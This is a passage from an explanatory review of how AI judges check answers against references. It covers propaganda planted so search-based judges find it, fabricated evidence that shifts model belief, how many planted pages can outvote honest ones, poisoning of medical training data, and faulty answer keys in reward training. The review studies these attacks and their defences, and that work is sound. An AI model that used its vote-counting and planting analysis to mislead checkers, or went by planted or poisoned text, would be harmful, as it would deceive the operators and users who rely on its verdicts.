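| Demos, 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | About 17% supported or amplified the claim |
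| GDI, 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 20% (Claude) and 34% (Mistral) presented it as true |
| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | Kremlin propaganda and general news on Ukraine | Under 10% matched a Kremlin narrative |

The audits used different models and definitions, but the choice of questions probably explains much of the difference in their results. GDI chose subjects for their lack of reliable coverage, while Greene and Shapiro drew on propaganda and news more broadly. A low average therefore offers little reassurance to an operator whose judge mostly checks obscure claims.

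Data voids don't explain every citation of a Russian source. In an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, questions about peace talks drew twice as many citations of Russian state-attributed sources as questions about Ukrainian refugees, even though the press covers peace talks heavily. Some of those citations may be legitimate, since an answer about negotiations may need to give Russia's official position.

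One way to stop a planted text at this step is to block known sites. GDI tried this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at ten in one condition and thirteen in the other. The sample is small, but one possible reason is that pages outside the list carried the same claims. Allowing only approved sources instead would give the operator much more control over what the judge treats as true.

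### How fabricated evidence changes belief

The effect of a planted text that reaches the judge depends on how the judge weighs it. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily fabricated evidence sways models. The study used 4,800 false claims in eight subject areas, ranging from obvious falsehoods to subtle distortions of real news stories. GPT-4.1 wrote the claims and the evidence for them. Seven models, counting one twice because it ran with and without reasoning, rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

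On the hardest third of the claims, GPT-5's average belief rose from 1.94 without evidence to 3.91 with fabricated support, crossing the midpoint of 3 from disbelief to belief. Across all models and levels of difficulty, belief rose by 93% on average. Percentages can mislead on a scale that starts at 1. GPT-5's belief rose by 140% on the easiest claims, compared with 102% on the hardest, but it went from 1.19 to only 2.86, which is still below the midpoint.

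Newer and stronger models were not much safer. GPT-5's result was close to that of the much older GPT-3.5-turbo, which reached 4.07 on the hardest claims. Qwen-turbo's ratings were 23.1% higher with reasoning than without. This fits experiments by Lee and colleagues, in which the reasoning versions of two judges followed false references more closely on science questions.

Crude first drafts of the fabricated evidence had little effect, and GPT-5's belief in the hardest claims fell slightly, to 1.72. But a single piece of the finished evidence raised GPT-5's belief by 85.4%. Wan and colleagues also asked GPT-5 for advice 800 times, on questions such as whether to get vaccinated, and the fabricated evidence changed 29% of its recommendations.

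Some of these increases are reasonable. A reader who sees several credible reports and nothing against them has some reason to believe the claim, and human experts also rated 89.5% of the fabricated evidence as credible. Each claim came only with supporting evidence, so the experiment resembles a search in which every relevant result was planted, and it doesn't measure the effect of one planted document among nine genuine ones.

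### Warning the judge about intent

Wan and colleagues propose a defence for cases where a judge can't disprove the evidence directly. A second model, the analyst, reads the evidence first and describes the likely intent behind it, such as quoting selectively to support a conclusion. The judge sees this warning before the evidence.

The table shows average belief in the hardest claims. The last three columns give the result with a warning from each of three analysts.

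| Judge | No evidence | Fabricated evidence | GPT-4.1 warning | GPT-5 warning | Qwen2.5-72B warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 3.91 | 2.81 | 3.37 | 3.51 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 4.07 | 3.00 | 3.49 | 3.59 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 3.85 | 2.99 | 3.44 | 3.52 |
| Qwen-turbo | 2.03 | 4.05 | 2.71 | 3.36 | 3.45 |

Every warning reduced belief, but none brought it back to its original level. The best analyst, GPT-4.1, had also written the false evidence, and it reversed a little over half of the increase in GPT-5's belief. A real checker can't count on using the same model as whoever planted the evidence. With either of the other analysts, all four judges still leaned towards believing the hardest claims.

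It is also unclear whether an analyst can recognise deception. To test whether intent was detectable, the researchers had GPT-5 classify the evidence as direct support, indirect support or opposition, and it classified about 99% as support. But honest evidence for a true claim also supports that claim. The test shows that a model can tell whether a text supports a claim, which is much easier than telling whether its writer is lying. If the analyst also warns about honest evidence, the judge may start to reject true claims. The main results don't measure this effect because they cover only false claims.

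### From belief to verdict

A change in belief matters only if it changes the verdict. Based on GPT-5's average ratings, an operator who approved every claim rated above 3 would reject the easiest false claims and approve the hardest. Individual ratings vary around the average, so the operator would also approve some easy false claims.

A verdict can also leave out caveats. GDI asked Claude whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI, it had not. Claude reported the Russian defence ministry's claim that it had, but added that it had found no independent confirmation. A filter with only two verdicts would drop that caveat unless the operator told the judge to reject unconfirmed claims.

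The verdict can also depend on chance. Mistral's answer to the question about Volnoye changed each of the eight times GDI asked it. In some answers it found no evidence that Russia had taken the village, and in others it presented the capture as settled fact. An operator who repeats the check would see this variation and could send the claim to a person.

### Judging each document alone

When a judge reads ten documents together, one persuasive document can affect how the judge interprets the other nine. An operator can prevent this by having the judge check the claim against each document separately and then taking a majority vote of the ten verdicts. A planted document then affects only its own vote, so a planter needs six of the ten documents to win a majority. Five would produce a tie, which the operator can treat as unresolved.

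This protection assumes that every honest document produces a correct vote. In practice, many retrieved pages cover the right subject but don't mention the claim, so the judge should record no vote for them. Let p be the number of planted documents and h the number of honest documents that address the claim. If the judge reads them all correctly, the planted side wins when

p > h

If seven of the ten pages don't mention the claim, two planted pages outvote the one genuine page that does. The operator could require supporting votes from six of the ten pages before approving a claim. This would block a false claim supported only by the two planted pages, but it would also block true claims that only a few pages cover.

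Mistakes by the judge also make the planter's task easier. Suppose that four of the ten documents are planted and the judge has a 10% chance of misreading each of the six honest ones in the planter's favour. If these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least two, which would give the planted side six votes, is

1 − 0.9⁶ − 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.11

There is a further 35% chance of exactly one mistake, which would produce a tie.

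Reading documents separately is a disadvantage when the answer depends on comparing them. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, judges could often tell that one internet standard had replaced another because they saw both abstracts. A judge that saw only the older document would have had much less reason to doubt it. Voting can also favour old information even when nobody has planted anything, for example when a search returns six outdated pages and four current ones.

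### Copies of one source

A majority vote is less reliable when the documents are not independent. If one person writes a false story and six websites publish it, the story gets six votes although it has only one source. One false claim in the 2026 audit by Marchl and colleagues was that 450 Ukrainians die each month crossing the Tisza river into Hungary to avoid military service. Ukrainian officials had counted 70 deaths in illegal crossings of all the country's borders since February 2022. Eleven Pravda sites carried the false claim, enough to fill all ten results in a search.

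To prevent this, the checker has to group documents by origin and give each group one vote. The table compares the two ways of counting.

| Documents retrieved | One vote per document | One vote per origin |
|---|---|---|
| Six copies of a false story, four independent honest reports | False claim wins 6 to 4 | False claim loses 1 to 4 |
| Six copies of a false story, four copies of one honest agency report | False claim wins 6 to 4 | Tie, 1 to 1 |
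| Ten copies of a false story | False claim wins 10 to 0 | False claim wins 1 to 0 |

Honest newspapers often reprint agency reports, so counting all copies of a report as one source can reduce the number of honest sources too. Identifying the origin is the difficult part. Software can find identical passages, but it may miss translations and rewritten versions. Different domain names are weak evidence that sites are independent, since the Pravda network has hundreds of sites. The checker also needs to look at who owns the sites and whether their articles all rely on the same original statement. Claude did some of this in its answer about Volnoye by pointing out that every report it had found came from Russian state media quoting the defence ministry.

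Even perfect grouping fails when a planted source is the only one on its subject, because no other source contradicts it. The operator can have the judge approve a claim only if at least two independent origins support it, and mark the rest as unconfirmed. The judge would then also mark many true local stories as unconfirmed because only one newspaper has reported them.

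## Checking without a reference

When no trustworthy reference exists, an operator can give the judge only the question and the candidate answer. This prevents a false reference from misleading the judge. But the judge must then rely on what it learned in training and on the answer's wording, and errors in a model's knowledge are harder to inspect than errors in a document.

### Asking the judge directly

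In the simplest method, the prompt contains the question and the candidate, and the judge returns a verdict:

v = J(q, c)

A developer can also ask the model for a score on a scale, or read the probability it assigns to the word "true", which separates confident verdicts from doubtful ones.

AI judges are inconsistent when they mark without a reference. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve judges rate responses to 5,000 prompts ten times each. Even the most consistent judges gave a response their most common mark for it only 70% to 80% of the time. The marks also clustered near the top of the scale. Llama-3-70B, marking out of five, gave the better of two responses a higher mark in 50.1% of pairs and the same mark in 42.5%.

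A developer can break these ties by averaging the possible marks, weighted by the probability the model gives to each:

mark = Σ n × P(n)

This ensures that the same input always gets the same mark, but the mark can still be wrong. Girrbach and colleagues compared these judges with preferences recorded from GPT-4, so their results are more about general quality than truth.

### Having the judge answer first

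The judge can also answer the question before it grades. It writes its own answer r̂ without seeing the candidate, and then compares the candidate with r̂:

r̂ = J(q)

v = J(q, r̂, c)

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, compared this method with direct judging for eleven models. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice set covering many subjects, answering first gave better verdicts once the judge could answer more than half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ on other question sets. They also warn that a judge whose own answer is wrong may penalise a correct candidate answer for not matching it.

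Krumdick and colleagues measured both effects in a test where GPT-4o had to pick the correct response from a pair. On questions it answered correctly, using its own answer as the reference raised its agreement with human experts, again measured by Cohen's kappa, from 0.78 to 0.86. On questions it got wrong, agreement fell from 0.30 to 0.16. Judges also accepted more wrong responses when they had written those responses themselves, especially when the reference was their own answer or when they had none. A judge that writes both the response and the reference can make the same mistake in each, so the wrong response matches the reference.

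### Sampling several answers

A model that is guessing often guesses differently each time, so disagreement between its answers can reveal an error. The checker puts the same question to the model several times with some randomness and groups the answers by meaning. It then calculates how spread out they are:

entropy = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If ten answers all name the same city, the entropy is 0. If five name one city and five another, it is about 0.69, and the checker treats the answer as suspect.

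This method struggles to detect errors that the model repeats every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 extra answers to each question and separated errors that varied across those answers from errors that stayed the same. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions. Each figure is the chance that a method rates a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

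| Method | Errors that vary | Errors the model repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Sampling and measuring entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier that reads the model's internal state | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same classifier plus one for a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Sampling misses errors that the model repeats every time, because the answers then have an entropy of zero, the same as when the model knows a fact perfectly. Among Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but at least as many that repeated.

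A second model helps because different models seldom repeat the same mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. But the classifiers in the table learned from answers that a judge had graded against a key, so this method needs references during training, though not when it checks an answer.

### Why live search is different

A judge that searches the web is still using a reference, namely the pages it finds. Searching can correct the judge's outdated knowledge, but it also exposes the judge to the old documents and planted pages described earlier. A system that can search does not always do so, so an operator who wants to know how it checked a claim has to find out whether it searched for that claim.

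Searching also adds a source of error, because a judge may treat a failed search as proof that something does not exist. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether models could tell real academic citations from invented ones. From memory, GPT-5.1 caught 83.7% of the invented citations and wrongly flagged 41.1% of the real ones. With up to five database lookups per citation, it caught 96.7% but wrongly flagged 47.8%, because it tended to flag a citation as soon as one lookup returned no match.

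The researchers got better results when a program checked the databases first and passed only unresolved citations to GPT-5.1. This combination caught 97.4% of invented citations and wrongly flagged 3.9% of real ones. They developed the program alongside the benchmark, so they treat these figures as an upper limit on performance.

### What the judge loses

A checker cannot detect some errors without the right document. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* describes a user who wanted to know what people usually pay to build another storey onto a home. The system's search returned three passages, and it replied that they did not contain the answer. A judge given only this reply found no error in any of three runs. When it was also given the passages, it identified a price range per square foot in one of them.

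The same researchers tested three judges on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have compared with source documents. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the documents it scored lower than the cheapest did with them.

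This comparison is somewhat unfair to reference-free checking, because the labels in LLM-AggreFact record whether a document supports a claim (faithfulness), and a judge cannot assess that without seeing the document. Looking for contradictions within the answer does not help much, because an answer can misreport its source without contradicting itself. When the researchers added such a check to a judge without the source, it found 30% of the marked errors, down from 65%, although it also raised fewer false alarms.

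Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested factuality more directly. They wrote 755 questions about perovskite solar cells and computed the answers from 45,441 records of real devices. Six systems answered every question, and three judges graded the 4,530 answers using the computed key, the material the systems had retrieved, or neither. The table shows the percentage of wrong verdicts.

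| Judge | With the key | With retrieved material | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.6 | 13.9 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.6 | 32.3 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.0 | 29.5 | 50.8 |

Without the key, Claude's error rate was 15.1%, but a judge that rejected every answer would have had an error rate of only 20.4%, because just 20.4% of the answers were correct. Claude rejected 30.7% of the correct answers and accepted 11.1% of the wrong ones. The retrieved material hardly helped, since eight passages cannot establish the median of a quantity reported in hundreds of papers.

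The errors also changed which system looked best. When the two Qwen judges had neither the key nor the retrieved material, both ranked first the system that answered from memory alone, which was right 4.2% of the time, the lowest figure of the six. Claude's mistakes were concentrated on the system that could query the device database. Claude accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers, perhaps because a precise figure from a database looks authoritative. It still accepted 26.0% when it could see the database queries and their results.

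In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) report that judges without a reference tended to overrate wrong answers in tests covering three languages. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of verdicts in some settings, and the new verdicts generally agreed better with human graders. Judges without references can also be too harsh. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, the main judge flagged 80% of the correct sentences in news summaries when it could not read the article. Its prompt listed types of error to look for, which may have made it more likely to report some. Operators therefore can't correct for a reference-free judge's errors by assuming they all go in one direction.

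### When a correct reference is the wrong kind

A reference answer can replace the missing source only on some tasks. On questions with a single answer, the judge in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* had a balanced accuracy of 0.645 with no supporting material, 0.852 with the relevant facts and 0.919 with the reference answer. Part of the last gain is automatic, because a correct candidate answer repeats the reference almost word for word.

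For news summaries, the same judge scored 0.565 with nothing to check against, 0.769 with the article, 0.552 with a reference summary written by a person, and 0.618 with both. The article alone raised precision, the share of the judge's complaints that were justified, from 0.544 to 0.739, and adding the reference summary removed 82% of that gain. A reference summary leaves out most of the article, so the summary being judged can include true details that the reference omits. The judge apparently treated such details as unsupported even when it had the article that supported them.

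### Acting on uninformed feedback

Some systems revise their answers in response to a judge's comments, so a wrong verdict can make an answer worse. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* measured this on IFEval, a set of writing tasks with constraints that a program can check, such as a length limit. Two models wrote 1,080 responses, a judge commented on them, and the models revised their work once. The table shows how many of the 1,664 constraints the responses then met.

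| Feedback to the model | Constraints met |
|---|---|
| Before any revision | 84% |
| Comments from a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| An instruction to revise, with no comments | 87% |
| Comments from a judge that also saw the task | 88% |
| An exact list of failed constraints | 90% |

The uninformed comments led the models to repair 90 constraints and break 331. When they were only told to revise, they repaired 98 and broke 56. In a separate test on 300 responses, the share of constraints met fell from 85% to 68% over three rounds of comments.

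A judge that is given no task at all is an extreme case. Deployed judges more often get the user's request but not the operator's additional rules. When the researchers simulated this by removing the constraints from the request, one round of comments still lowered the share of constraints met by eight percentage points.

Revision alone can also lower accuracy. On a set of factual questions, accuracy fell from 77% to 73% after the model revised its answers using comments from a judge that saw the question but not the supporting facts. Telling the model to revise without any comments lowered accuracy to 74%, so most of the loss may have come from asking it to change answers that were already right.

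### The reference in the judge's memory

A judge given no reference still compares the candidate with something, usually what it remembers from its training data. In one experiment, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found that a judge flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer and 54% when it also saw the question. The paper suggests that the question prompted the judge to form its own answer and use it as a reference. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is uncertain.

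A model's memory can go out of date, just as a written reference can. Kim and colleagues found that most language models are too quick to flag papers published after their training data ends. Reminding a model of its cutoff date reduced these false alarms, but mostly because the model declined to give a verdict. Outdated knowledge is only part of the problem with citations. Models working from memory wrongly flagged between 5% and 70% of real citations, even though nearly all of those citations were to papers from 2021 to 2023.

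In January 2026, two AI products rejected true news for this reason. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that Wired magazine asked chatbots about the capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro hours after the United States seized him in a raid. ChatGPT, in a version whose training data ended in September 2024, answered "That didn’t happen." Perplexity, a search service, also denied the capture and suggested that such claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

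Two days later, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. Its developers are unlikely to have retrained it in two days, so CJR blames the system's inconsistent decisions about when to search. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the AI critic Gary Marcus notes that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake. These were chatbots answering a question, but a judge that relied on the same memory without searching would have marked an accurate report as false.

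Training data can also be slanted. If it covers one country's driving laws far more than another's, a model may apply the first country's minimum driving age and reject an answer that is correct for the second. Training data can also include propaganda. DFRLab found Pravda articles in a public web archive, which shows that such text is available to developers but not that any model has learned its claims.

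Finally, somebody can deliberately poison the training data. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack by inserting false medical information into a popular training dataset. Even a small amount produced models that could endanger patients. Poisoned training data could affect every judge built on the resulting model, whether or not it searches, while a planted web page can mislead only the judges that retrieve it. An operator's logs can show which judges retrieved a planted page, but they would contain no document to inspect if the training data were poisoned.

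Alber and colleagues propose catching the resulting errors by checking a model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of recorded relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. This brings back an external reference, which somebody has to keep accurate.

### When a reference is worth using

Since both methods make mistakes, an operator has to estimate which makes fewer. The estimate uses the same quantities that determine how a faulty key distorts a benchmark score: the share of wrong references (ε), the share of correct candidates (p), and the chance that a wrong candidate matches a wrong reference (m).

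A judge that always follows the reference, and compares it with the candidate perfectly, makes mistakes only when the reference is wrong. It then rejects the correct candidates and accepts the wrong ones that match, so its error rate is

ε[p + (1 − p)m]

If a reference-free judge is wrong on a share e of the same items, the reference produces fewer errors when

ε < e / [p + (1 − p)m]

With e = 0.15, p = 0.9 and m = 0.2, the limit is 0.15 / 0.92, or about 16%. The tax benchmark that Xiao and Cai corrected had a wrong answer for 27 of its 300 questions, or 9%, so its original key would have been worth using under these conditions, but a key with a quarter of its answers wrong would not.

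Because the denominator can never exceed 1, the reference is the better choice for any p and m if references are wrong less often than the reference-free judge. When most candidates are correct, m has little effect on the limit. At p = 0.9, the limit is 16.7% if wrong candidates never match the wrong reference and 15% if they always do. At p = 0.5, the same change in m lowers the limit from 30% to 15%.

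The formula also covers a judge that answers each question first and uses its own answer as the reference. Here ε is the share of questions the judge gets wrong, so a judge that answers 70% correctly has ε = 0.3. The value of m is likely to be high if the same model, or a similar one, wrote the candidates.

The reference-free error rate is not a fixed property of a judge, because it depends on the mix of candidates. If the judge rejects a share β of correct candidates and accepts a share α of wrong ones, then

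e = pβ + (1 − p)α

In the solar-cell test by Han and colleagues, Claude's figures without the key were β = 0.307 and α = 0.111. The table applies them to systems of different quality, assuming that α and β stay the same and that m = 0.2.

| Share of correct candidates | Reference-free error | Reference is better if fewer are wrong than |
|---|---|---|
| 20.4% (as measured) | 15.1% | 42% |
| 50% | 20.9% | 35% |
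| 90% | 28.7% | 31% |

On questions this hard, even a poor answer key would beat a strong judge's unaided opinion. On easy questions that the judge knows well, its unaided error rate e might be 2%, so the key would need to be almost perfect to do better.

The calculation assumes that judges always follow the reference, but Lee and colleagues found that they sometimes override it, which can either prevent an error or cause one. It also assumes that judges make no mistakes when the reference is correct. Claude made few such mistakes, and accounting for them lowers the first limit in the table only from 42% to 41%.

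The values of p and m must describe the questions whose references are wrong, which may be harder than the rest. The values of e and ε should come from the same kind of question. An old answer key contains more errors about facts that change, but a judge's memory is also less reliable about them, so an average over all subjects could favour the wrong method for both recent news and settled science. If somebody has planted a reference to get a particular claim approved, the overall value of ε doesn't measure the risk of error on that claim.

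The formula also counts a false acceptance and a false rejection as equally bad. Suppose a system produces 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and a reference-free judge rejects 100 of the correct answers and accepts 50 of the wrong ones, an error rate of 15%. If 16% of references are wrong and m = 0.2, a judge that follows its references rejects 144 correct answers and accepts about three wrong ones. The two judges make almost the same number of errors, 150 and about 147. But a hospital that wants to stop false medical advice would prefer the judge that follows references, while a service that loses customers whenever it withholds a good answer might prefer the reference-free one.

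To use the rule, an operator needs trustworthy verdicts on a sample of real items. Kranti and Vajjala similarly recommend testing a judge with references on a sample before relying on it without them. A small sample leaves considerable doubt. If experts find 20 wrong references among 200, the true share could plausibly be from 7% to 15%. That range is below the 16% limit in the first example, but the estimate of e is uncertain too. If the reference-free error rate were 10% instead of 15%, the limit would fall to about 11%.

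## Training a model against a faulty reference

When developers train a model against an answer key, they ask the model the same questions many times and reward answers that match the key. A single wrong entry can therefore push the model towards the same mistake on every pass.

### From verdict to reward

In mathematics and code, this training usually takes the form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe it as the basis of most open reasoning models. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it does not. In mathematics the checker is often a short program, which never overrides the key as some judges do. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then compares each reward with the rest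 of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely, along with the reasoning that led to them, and makes answers with a negative advantage less likely. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change.

Suppose developers train a model on the outdated key that gives China as the most populous country. The model answers the question eight times.

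| Answer | Times given | Advantage if the key says India | Advantage if the key says China |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 5 | +0.77 | −0.38 |
| China | 1 | −1.29 | +2.65 |
| Another country | 2 | −1.29 | −0.38 |

When the key is "China", one of the eight answers earns a reward of 1, so the group mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The matching answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about +2.65, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about −0.38. The five correct answers receive the same penalty as the two that are wrong under either key. If the model had never answered "China", all eight rewards and advantages would be 0, and the model would learn nothing from the question.

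The penalty on each correct answer grows as the model gives fewer of them. When four of the eight answers match the faulty key, those four get an advantage of +1 and the four correct answers get −1. When seven match, the one remaining "India" gets −2.65. Once all eight match, there is no training signal left, and the model keeps the error.

### Wrong labels the model can produce

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of wrong label (an incorrect answer in the key). An active wrong label, such as "China", is one the model can generate. An inactive one, such as "Liechtenstein", never appears among the model's answers, so it wastes computation but doesn't reward a false answer.

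A model gives almost any answer at least a tiny chance, so whether it learns a wrong label depends on how often it already writes that label. If it writes the label 5% of the time, the chance of at least one match in eight answers is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, and over ten passes a match is almost certain. If it writes the label once in 10,000 answers, the chance over ten passes is below 1%. Reinforcement can't start until an answer matches the wrong label, so errors that a model already tends to make are easier to reinforce than random ones. Each match is rewarded, which makes the error more common and further matches more likely.

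Yang and colleagues compared inactive and active labels by training a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 800 mathematics problems. The inactive labels were strings the model was unlikely to write, and the active ones were wrong answers it had just produced. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and on three tests of science and general knowledge. Before training, the model scored 24.8% on the mathematics benchmarks and 27.7% on the other tests.

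| Share of wrong labels | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Active labels did more damage at every level, and at 90% they left the model worse than before training. In mathematics, though, the two kinds did similar damage between 30% and 70%, and the gap was larger in subjects the model had not trained on. The active labels also changed to match the model's latest mistakes, so they stayed active. A fixed wrong key can become inactive if the model stops making that mistake, so it may do less harm than the active labels did here.

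A judge that uses its own knowledge could make some active labels inactive. It might reject both the false answer and the true one, as GPT-4o did with absurd references, which would leave the group without a training signal. This would protect less against plausible errors, which a model is also most likely to produce. A judge that follows its reference as closely as GPT-5 did would reward the false answer whenever it appeared.

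### The dispute over tolerance

Work from 2025 suggested that training can tolerate many wrong labels. Some small models lost little accuracy in mathematics when 60% of their labels were wrong. Shao and colleagues reported that a model trained entirely on incorrect labels came within 5% of one trained on clean labels when tested on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined the labels Shao and colleagues had used, which were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked wrong. In a sample of 20, eight were correct. Sometimes the problem had several valid answers and the original key listed only one, and sometimes the checker failed to match an answer written in a different form. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer, compared the labels with these lists,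 and had a second model look for matches the comparison had missed. They removed 16.4% of the labels and kept 12,769 problems. They checked 100 of the second model's decisions by hand and found no errors.

They then trained the same model on the wrong labels that remained. Compared with the model trained on clean labels, its accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on the AIME and AMC competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box. Much of the apparent success with wrong labels may therefore have come from learning the answer format, so an improvement over the untrained model is weak evidence that it learned any mathematics from the labels.

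The removed labels covered about 2,500 problems, a lot of correct training data. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that Qwen models learned nearly as much mathematics from eight problems as from 2,048. If so few correct labels are enough, a model can do well with a mostly wrong answer key by learning from the correct labels. The number of correct labels may then matter as well as their share. Yang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With half the labels wrong, increasing the number of problems from 800 to 4,000 raised accuracy in mathematics from 35.5% to 37.8% with active labels and from 36.1% to 40.5% with inactive ones.

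Evidence of tolerance also comes from experiments that reversed rewards at random, which is a different kind of error from a faulty reference. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of answers. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the model's average score stayed within one point of its score after training without errors, although at 20% the data are also consistent with a loss of nearly three points. A wrong answer key causes the same error each time the model returns to a problem, but here a new random draw decided each time whether to reverse the results, so correct answers were rewarded more often than penalized.

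*Rate or Fate?* (2026) sets out a theory of when such errors slow learning and when they reverse it. The deciding quantity is

J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

J is the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If J is positive, correct answers become more common during training, though more slowly than with a perfect checker. If J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. If 20% of the checker's verdicts are randomly reversed, J is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on every question. On a question with a wrong reference answer, the checker accepts no correct answers and a share m of the wrong ones, so J = −m, and the best possible result is no learning, when m = 0.

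Across a whole training set with a share ε of wrong keys, and assuming the model is equally accurate on sound and faulty questions,

J = (1 − ε) − εm = 1 − ε(1 + m)

With 60% wrong keys and m = 0.2, J is 0.28, so the theory predicts slow progress. With every key wrong, J is −0.2. This would explain why results were good at 60% and poor at 100%, but only if what the model learns on questions with correct keys carries over to those with wrong keys. The theory also leaves out differences between models. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when experimenters reversed the rewards on 30% of questions, even though J was still 0.4.

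Rahman and colleagues found similar differences with wrong labels. They replaced correct labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, so the wrong labels were active at the start. With up to 30% of labels wrong, most models did about as well as with clean labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong. Llama models did worse in those subjects once 50% of labels were wrong, as did Qwen models on puzzles about graphs and grids. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models had learned before this training. After they trained a Llama model on much more mathematical text and then on worked examples of reasoning, it improved even with 70% of labels wrong.

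The disagreement is partly about how large a loss is tolerable. Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5 points at 10% wrong labels, rising to 9.8 at 100%, and concluded that no level of wrong labels is safe. Plesner and colleagues saw losses of one or two points and called imperfect checking good enough. The measurements are compatible at low error rates. A developer might reasonably choose either to check another thousand labels or to train for longer, depending on the cost.

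Results from training on real annotation mistakes are less reassuring. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset in which a model turns a question into a database query, and found that human annotators had made errors in 372 of them. They trained five large models on the original examples and on corrected versions, then tested them on questions whose answers people had also corrected. Models scored between 5.7 and 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. An algorithm designed to compensate for wrong labels did not consistently help.

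Isolated errors may also be less dangerous than errors with a common cause, because a model has to learn each isolated wrong answer separately but can learn a repeated error as a rule. Gupta and Joshi describe an extreme case in which a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. The tax benchmark had 27 wrong answers because its program left out an instruction. A model trained on that answer key could learn to skip the instruction on every tax return.

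### Why a rising reward can mislead

Developers usually watch the average reward during training, but a wrong answer key may not lower it. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the model earned 149% more reward on the wrong labels than on clean ones, because the wrong labels came from its own earlier mistakes. Its answers also became less varied, so it had less chance of finding a better solution. They call this a confirmation bias loop. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama's reward curve in mathematics was almost the same regardless of how many labels were wrong. Only a separate test with a correct answer key would have revealed the problem.

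Labels that are easier to reinforce don't necessarily do more harm, however. Zhu and Kang also trained a model on random whole numbers as labels, and its accuracy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started, which had not happened when the labels were the model's own mistakes. One possible reason is that a plausible wrong answer still rewards an attempt at the problem, while a random number rewards whichever guess happens to match. If only one of the 16 answers in a group matched, it would get an advantage of about +3.9. The strings in the experiment by Yang and colleagues were almost impossible to guess, which may be why they did much less damage.

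### Letting the model correct the key

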